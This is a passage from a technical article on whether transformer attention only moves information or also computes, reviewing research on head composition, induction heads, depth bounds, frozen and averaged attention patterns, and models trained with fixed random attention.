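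A cleaner result comes from Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer models without MLP layers to read a list of items with labels and then give the label of one item. In a simplified version of the model, they proved that under idealised conditions training can only ever change 19 numbers, whatever the size of the model. Several of these stand for different kinds of composition. In practice, only three grew large:

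- one makes each label attend to the item before it;
- one makes the final item attend to the label that now holds a copy of that item, which is K-composition;
- one outputs the label found there.

These three numbers did not include the one that would have let the second head pass on the first head's output as a virtual head. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and kept the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly faster. This shows that training can produce K-composition without V-composition. It doesn't show how often language models use K-composition, because they chose a task that an induction head solves.

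The first head's output also has little direct influence on the answer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) held the second layer's patterns and values fixed and then deleted the outputs of the first layer's heads. Accuracy fell from 99.99% to 99.98%.

### All three kinds in one task

Results from other tasks are less clear-cut. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Rabin Adhikari trained tiny models on a simplified version of the "Mary and John" task. The model reads two names, then one of them again, then a separator, and has to give the name that occurred once. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences.

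A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names about half the probability. With two heads in the layer, it was always right. One head writes roughly the sum of the two names and the other writes roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one, so the incorrect name largely cancels. Because the model has only one layer, its heads can't compose, so the task doesn't require composition, at least when every sequence follows such a rigid template.

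Adhikari then trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, and removed the first head's output from the second head's queries, keys and values, one at a time.

| Route removed | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries (Q-composition) | about 100% |
| Values (V-composition) | about 93% |
| Keys (K-composition) | about 27% |

The abstract summarises this as composition "primarily through query-key interactions", which fits poorly with the figure for V-composition. The body of the paper more accurately names Q- and V-composition as the important ones. The figures aren't shares of a total, since they add up to well over 100%. Guessing between the two names would be right half the time, so a drop to zero suggests that the removal pushed the second head towards the wrong name instead of just removing information it needed.

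GPT-2 small uses all three routes for the full task. According to the 2022 study that traced its circuit, previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads feed the values of the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads then feed the queries of the heads that copy out the answer, steering those heads away from the repeated name. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) checked these links in *Every Component Is a Lookup* by tracing contributions backwards through ordinary runs. On each of the three routes, the expected group appeared in at least 95% of the traces and typically ranked among the top three contributors. The S-inhibition heads typically ranked first in the queries of the copying heads but only tenth in their keys. Such traces measure contribution, not causal effect, but the 2022 study had already established the links by intervening.

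The position of the repeated name travels by V-composition until it reaches the S-inhibition heads, and up to that point the slogan that attention only moves information holds. From there, the position information changes where other heads attend.

### How many layers a chain of lookups needs

Theorists have asked whether one layer could do an induction head's job without steering. In Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, the model has to output whatever followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. They proved that a one-layer transformer can do this for texts of $n$ tokens only if

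$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n,$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the dimension of the vectors, $p$ the number of bits of precision and $c$ a constant. Two layers can do it with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and a precision that grows only like $\log n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice holds a list of $k$ bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. Together they write a text with a token before each bit. Bob makes the token before his chosen bit a question mark and all the others 0, and the text ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task then outputs the bit Bob wants.

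In a single layer, the score of each bit depends on that bit, its position and the final question mark, but not on the token before it. Alice can therefore compute each head's weighted average over her bits by herself. She sends Bob these averages and their total weights, which takes about $hmp$ bits for all the heads together, and Bob adds the contribution of his own tokens to compute the answer. But Bob could have chosen any of the $k$ bits, so every scheme needs a message of at least $k$ bits, and $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

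The result holds even if the queries, keys and values, and the final step that turns the vector into an answer, are arbitrary functions of each position's vector. Unlimited processing at each position, such as an enormous MLP layer, can't make up for the missing layer of attention. But the bound is loose at ordinary sizes. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits has $hmp = 147{,}456$, so the theorem hardly rules out a one-layer model for texts of 2,048 tokens. Experiments, rather than the theorem, show that such models don't form induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that one-layer models gained an ability to learn from the context that they had otherwise lacked when their design was altered to mix each token's key with the key of the token before.

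An earlier paper by the same three theorists, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, deals with longer chains. After finding the token that followed the last copy of the current one, the model repeats the search from there, $k$ times in all. One might expect this to take about $k$ layers, but they proved that

$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

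layers with one head each are enough. The first two layers carry out one induction step at every position and store a pointer to the place found. In the next layer, each position attends to the place its pointer gives and copies the pointer stored there, which leads two steps back. Another layer gives four steps, then eight. A chain of 1,000 lookups therefore needs 11 layers. Each doubling uses a stored pointer as a query, which is Q-composition, and brings back another stored pointer, which is V-composition.

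Small transformers learned to do this. On texts of 100 tokens, models with four layers managed chains of up to 4 lookups, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate pointers in the proof.

It is harder to prove that fewer layers would not be enough. Sanford and colleagues show that, if a well-known conjecture about parallel computers is true, the depth must grow like $\log k$ unless the model is very wide. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) studies a more complicated chain, in which each step also takes a new input from the question. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes a proven depth bound for composing two-argument functions in this way, but describes the question as apparently still open for plain chains.

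A one-layer model can also follow a chain by writing out its intermediate results. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes the obvious method, in which each new token is the content of the cell the previous token points to. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer model needs at least $k$ such tokens unless it is very large.

### Attention as communication

A comparison with networks of computers connects the conjecture to transformers. In the standard model of these networks, Massively Parallel Computation, each machine holds a small part of the data. In every round, each machine can do any calculation on what is in its own memory and send a limited number of messages. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with $R+1$ layers can imitate $R$ rounds, and that a number of rounds proportional to a transformer's depth is enough to imitate it, within certain limits on size.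 In the first of these proofs, attention delivers the messages, and functions applied at each position do the machines' calculations.

This result assumes the division of labour that the slogan describes, so it can't be evidence for it. Sanford and colleagues state that their version of a transformer "permits arbitrary element-wise computation" and restricts only how positions interact. That is a sensible choice for counting rounds of communication, which was their aim. But a theory that puts no limit on computation at a single position can't show how a real transformer divides its work between attention and MLP layers.

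The second proof even supports the opposite view. To imitate one attention layer, it assigns a machine to every *pair* of tokens to multiply one token's query by the other's key, and uses more machines to add up the terms of the softmax. The machines therefore compute the scores and the softmax, and only the delivery of the vectors is communication.

### Algorithm or repeated retrieval

Muşat and colleagues call an induction head "a simple but powerful algorithm" and also describe both of its layers as retrieving something. Both descriptions are accurate, and they would conflict only if retrieval could not also be computation.

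Calling the circuit an algorithm relies on the sense of computing as branching, because the result of one step determines which data the next step uses. Two other senses also support this reading, because the answer is a nonlinear function of the text and can be read out linearly only after the second head has run, even with access to every position.

Calling this repeated retrieval assumes that computing means doing something other than copying. The head delivers the "fox" from position 3, and with ideal OV circuits every step copies something that was already there. Retrieval is therefore a fair description of each step, but a much less convincing one of the whole, because a program made only of mov instructions also just copies, and it can carry out any algorithm.

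A more careful version of the retrieval view holds that steering isn't a new kind of operation, because K-composition is ordinary movement followed by ordinary matching. The first head moves "red" to "fox", and the second matches and copies. The altered design supports this, since one layer was enough once the architecture itself brought in the previous token's key. This seems right about induction heads, but the matching still happens inside attention, and it already counted as computing in every sense except producing something other than a copy. Moving and matching are also harder to separate in longer chains. The second lookup needs an address that the first match produces, so the model can't do all of the moving first and all of the matching afterwards.

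MLP layers can also be written as lookups, so anyone who still classes steering as mere retrieval has to say what MLP layers do differently. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier layers can influence both a head's values and how much of each it adds, but can influence only the amounts in an MLP layer, because its values are fixed. There is therefore no V-composition into an MLP layer, and everything it does with its input is steering, in the sense that the input affects only those amounts.

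The comparison isn't perfect, because a ReLU neuron's activation can grow without limit and so pass on a quantity, whereas attention weights have to add up to one. But passing on a quantity is closer to what people mean by "moving" than by "computing".

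## What happens when trained models lose input-dependent patterns

Some heads compare tokens and some steer other heads, and both effects first appear as changes in an attention pattern. Case studies of individual heads don't show how much a model's overall behaviour depends on such changes. A more direct approach is to stop the patterns from changing with the input and see what the model can still do. Researchers have tried three versions of this, which answer different questions.

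| Intervention | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing: record a head's pattern on a text and reuse it on the same text | What the head carries, given where it attends | Whether the model needed to calculate the pattern, since the output is the same either way |
| Averaging: replace a trained head's pattern with an average over many texts | How much the trained model relies on the ways its patterns differ from the average | Whether a model could have learned to manage without those differences |
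| Training with fixed patterns: train a new model whose patterns never depend on the text | Which tasks a model can learn without input-dependent patterns | How an ordinary model does those tasks |

### Frozen patterns in attribution graphs

Elhage and colleagues froze patterns in a thought experiment, and Anthropic's researchers later made the same step part of a working method in *Circuit Tracing*. They wanted to label each line in an attribution graph with the size of one feature's influence on another, which works only if the influences add up:

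$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$, $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature or token $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. Any route through a head includes an attention weight. If that weight could change with $a_s$, $w_{s\to t}$ would not be constant, so the researchers froze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation steps.

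The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds that a feature's input must pass to activate it. In the simplified model, attention therefore only moves information, and the features that stand in for the MLP layers do everything else. This would be true of the graphs whatever the original model did, because their design leaves out any computation in the QK circuits.

The omission matters in one of the researchers' examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends on a second "Aunt", and it correctly continues with "Sally". The graph shows a strong line from the first "Sally" to the answer, so it explains only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. No line represents the match between the two "Aunts" that would lead an induction head to the first "Sally". The researchers concede this might count as a step backwards, since earlier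 methods could explain the same behaviour in much smaller models.

Kamath and colleagues later recovered part of the missing explanation with QK attribution. Some of the heads that fetch "Sally" find it through a feature that marks the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed that feature from only these heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, probably because other heads began attending to "Sally" when the usual ones stopped. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many alterations. Freezing patterns can therefore hide a model's ability to compensate, as well as why it attends to a particular token.

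In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers warned that frozen patterns made many graphs "essentially useless" and wrote that they had concentrated on case studies in which attention patterns were not the interesting part. This selection matters when using the published graphs as evidence about the slogan. The interesting steps in them do tend to happen in the features that replace MLP layers, but the method put all the nonlinear steps there, and the researchers chose prompts on which this did little harm.

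MLP layers are also linear once their gates are fixed, so one could just as well reverse the convention and freeze the gates instead of the patterns. Attention would then contain all the remaining nonlinearity, apart from normalisation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) uses another convention. Its method searches for the signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another, so its diagrams consist of components that influence attention. These conventions can all be useful, but none is evidence about which layers compute. Getting that evidence requires an experiment that could have gone either way, such as giving the model a different pattern and measuring how much worse it does.

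### Average patterns in older models

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, ran such an experiment on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. They averaged each head's attention pattern over many texts, position by position, and used that average for every text. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal vectors for each of six tasks. Replacing the patterns in every head lowered scores by 8% on average and by at most 20%. Replacing them in half of the heads made little difference in almost all cases.

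The researchers concluded that attention is less important to these models than people usually think. But their control experiments on the smaller RoBERTa model show that some of the tasks hardly need attention at all. In one of these experiments, they set every attention pattern to zero, which removes the heads' contribution. The last column below is the drop from averaging divided by the drop from removal.

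| Task | Normal score | Average patterns | Heads removed | Share of the heads' contribution lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 75% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 42% |
| Is a film review positive? | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Which words are names? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 9% |
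| What part of speech is each word? | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0% |

The percentages are rough, especially where the scores are close together, but they suggest that heads matter a great deal for finding names, even though the same attention pattern works for nearly any text. They suggest that most of what heads contribute to judging whether one sentence follows from another depends on the particular text. Hassid and colleagues also found that models that were originally better lost more performance, which gives some reason to expect larger losses in newer models.

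### Building a mean field

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) average over token types instead of positions. A token type is an entry in the vocabulary, such as "river", as opposed to one occurrence of it in a text. They call the result a mean field, a physics term for an average that replaces many individual interactions.

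For each head, they ran the model on about two million tokens of web text and recorded two things. $W_{st}$ is the average attention that a token of type $s$ gives to each visible copy of type $t$, and $\mu_t$ is the average vector that the head's OV circuit produces from type $t$. To predict the head's output at a token of type $s$ in a new text, they count the copies $n_t$ of each visible type, rescale the weights to add up to one, and average:

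$$\hat A_t = \frac{n_t W_{st}}{\sum_{u} n_u W_{su}}, \qquad \hat z = \sum_t \hat A_t\, \mu_t.$$

Suppose the attention weight from "bank" averages 0.1 to each "the" and 0.3 to each "river". If a text contains two copies of "the" and one "river" before "bank", the unscaled weights are 0.2 for the two copies of "the" together and 0.3 for "river". If we leave out the attention from "bank" to itself, the rescaled weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Reordering the three words before "bank" wouldn't change them.

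Unlike the averages of Hassid and colleagues, this replacement still depends on which words are in the text. It can also keep any tendency of one word to attend to another that fits in a table of word pairs. It discards word order and all the contextual information that earlier layers computed. Because it removes that information from the values as well as from the attention pattern, the experiment removes more than input-dependent attention.

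### A gap that opens during training

Adler and colleagues replaced every head with the mean field in Pythia models of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. They made the replacement wherever the attending token was one of the 1,000 most common types, about 65% of positions, and kept the model's own heads elsewhere. They then measured the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Each additional nat of loss means that this probability is typically 2.7 times lower.

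For about the first 100 training steps, the substitution changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat in all three models. The models were learning quickly during this time, as their loss without the substitution fell by more than three nats. At 0.13 billion training tokens, using the mean field even lowered the loss of the models with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, by 0.001 and 0.006 nats. Extending the substitution to the 4,000 most common types, which cover 80% of positions, hardly changed the early result for the smallest model.

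The gap opened quickly from about step 128 and kept growing through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in Pythia. The table gives the losses at about 100 billion training tokens for the two larger Pythia models and for OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and training data.

| Model | Normal loss (nats) | Loss added by the mean field |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.85 | 2.49 |
| Pythia 12B | 2.65 | 2.81 |
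| OLMo-2-7B | 2.41 | 2.66 |

An extra 2.49 nats of loss makes the correct token about 12 times less likely. With the mean field in place, all three models have a loss between 5.0 and 5.5, although their normal losses differ more clearly with size and training. The researchers suggest that word statistics set this limit and that models improve by moving away from it.

The early result occurs because heads at first gather up whatever words are present, with little selection. In an untrained Pythia model, a head's attention to different token types varies only by a factor of about 1.5, as expected from random weights. The averages $W_{st}$ then barely change until about step 128, while the embeddings, values and MLP layers learn. At this stage, the claim that attention only moves information describes what heads do fairly accurately. The same experiment shows that the claim becomes less accurate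 later in training, even though the architecture and its equations stay the same.

It is less clear that induction explains the start of the gap. In the smallest Pythia model, a head's induction score did not correlate significantly with its departure from its mean field up to step 256, by which time the gap had begun to open. The correlation was 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 when induction heads formed. Something else must have caused the first departures, possibly simple sensitivity to word order, which the mean field also lacks.

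### Unusual routing and context-dependent values

Because the mean field replaces values as well as patterns, Adler and colleagues split the difference between a head's real output $z$ and the prediction $\hat z$ into two parts:

$$z - \hat z = \sum_t (A_t - \hat A_t)\, v_t \;+\; \sum_t \hat A_t\,(v_t - \mu_t).$$

$A_t$ is the total attention the head gives to type $t$ in this text, and $v_t$ is the average vector it carries from those positions. The first sum measures unusual routing, where the head attends to some words more or less than usual. The second measures the effect of context-dependent values, where an attended word's vector differs from its average because of what earlier layers have added.

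The researchers measured the overall deviation as one minus the cosine of the angle between $z$ and $\hat z$, averaged over all heads, and divided it between the two sources. They did this for repeating sequences, few-shot prompts (lists of examples such as "hot: cold" that the model has to continue), ordinary web text and random tokens.

| Model and text | Loss added by the mean field (nats) | Deviation from routing | Deviation from values |
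|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, repeated sequence | 9.19 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2, few-shot | 9.90 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, web text | 2.36 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2, random tokens | −0.82 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, repeated sequence | 14.01 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, few-shot | 18.02 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, web text | 2.36 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B, random tokens | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

On web text, unusual routing accounts for about 60% of the deviation in both models. This is evidence that trained heads change where they attend depending on the text, and that this change matters at least as much as what earlier layers have added to the values. The exact share depends on how the deviation is split, because the formula counts the combined effect as routing when a head gives unusual weight to a word whose vector is also unusual. Routing is also high for random tokens, which are unlike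 the web text used to compute the averages, so a high figure doesn't prove that a head is doing anything useful.

Gemma's results on random tokens are another reason for caution about the losses. Nothing in such a text helps to predict the next token, and shuffling it changes Gemma's loss by only 0.21 nats. Yet the mean field adds 2.00 nats, almost as much as the 2.36 it adds on web text. The researchers describe the substitution as harmless on random tokens, but that is true only of GPT-2. In Gemma, much of the added loss may come from giving later layers vectors unlike any they received in training, so the 2.36 nats should not be read as the value of input-dependent attention. The losses on repeated sequences and few-shot prompts are so much larger that unfamiliar vectors are unlikely to explain them.

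A small deviation doesn't show that a head only moves information, either. When the researchers ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 by how far their average output for each token type departs from the mean field, the duplicate-token heads came near the bottom. A table of word pairs can record that each word attends to its own type, so the mean field keeps the comparison these heads make. Previous-token heads also came near the bottom. The mean field predicts them badly in any one text, but the errors cancel out over many texts. Three induction heads were among the top 20, but five of the top seven heads carry information about position. The ranking separates heads whose behaviour depends on context from those that depend on the words involved, and either kind can make comparisons.

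Averages can also fit a model well and still miss what it needs for individual predictions. In a separate test, the researchers used mean fields to predict the average vector of each common token type at every layer of GPT-2, and the predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the true vectors. But such an average removes most of the differences between occurrences of the same word, which a model needs to continue a particular text.

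### Training with fixed patterns

Training a model without input-dependent patterns from the start avoids the problem of unfamiliar vectors, because the model never learns to depend on those patterns. Adler and colleagues mention earlier attempts, including the Synthesizer (2021), which was competitive even with random patterns, and a 2020 translation model that kept its quality when all but one head in each encoder layer had a fixed positional pattern.

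Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, looked more closely at which tasks models do worse on without input-dependent patterns. In their model, MixiT, each attention pattern is a table of random numbers that stays the same for every text and throughout training. The numbers are scaled so that each position mostly keeps its own vector, which prevents rank collapse. The value matrices, MLP layers and embeddings are trained as usual.

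They compared MixiT with a standard transformer and with Frozen-QK, a model whose query and key matrices keep their random starting values. Despite the name, Frozen-QK's attention patterns still depend on the text, because the vectors that enter those matrices do.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
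| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Retrieving a value from a list | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |

In the retrieval task, the model reads between 1 and 30 random key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and has to give the value that went with it. MixiT scores 11.24%. With every list length equally likely, picking one of the listed values at random would be right about 13% of the time. MixiT may have learned that the answer is somewhere in the list, but there is no sign that it learned to use the key.

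Despite their equal memorisation scores, the models differ in capacity. In a comparison with smaller models, the standard transformer still memorised every pair, while MixiT memorised 67%. MixiT had only 8% fewer trainable parameters, so learned, input-dependent attention seems to help even with storing facts. Freezing the MLP layers instead reduced the score to 19%, so they contribute more to memorisation than attention does, but don't account for all of it.

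MixiT's language-modelling loss was 3.73 on Wikipedia text and 4.08 on educational web pages, compared with 2.78 and 3.05 for the standard model. It typically gave the correct token between a third and two fifths of the probability that the standard model did. That is a large gap, although one might have expected a model with no useful attention patterns to do worse.

These scores do not show how an ordinary transformer solves the tasks that MixiT can also solve. When training can't adjust the patterns, the model may learn a method that relies more on the MLP layers, as happened with constant attention in the Pizza experiments. Using the same pattern for every input can even speed up learning. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares transformers with MLP-Mixer, which learns one mixing table and uses it for every input. MLP-Mixer learned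 an artificial linear task about ten times faster than transformers did. It did worse than them on a task based on cellular automata, where every position needs the same small window of neighbours, probably because it had to learn that window separately for each position.

Dong and colleagues say MixiT fails because attention with a fixed pattern is linear in its input, so it can't approximate a nonlinear function such as induction. This is correct for the attention layers, but it can't fully explain the model's failures, because the model also has MLP layers and perfectly learned modular addition, which is nonlinear too. A fixed pattern could in principle bring a coded mixture of the whole list to the last position, where a large enough MLP layer could find the right value. In the experiment, training did not find such a solution in models of this size.

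Frozen-QK is the more informative comparison because its query and key matrices are as random and untrained as MixiT's patterns. It still retrieved the right value in 97% of cases, and inspection showed one head attending to the previous token and an induction head in the next layer. The other weights had learned to produce vectors that the random matrices happened to match usefully. Its loss on educational web pages was 3.16, only 0.11 above the standard model's. MixiT therefore falls short because its patterns cannot change with the text, rather than because it lacks trained query and key weights.
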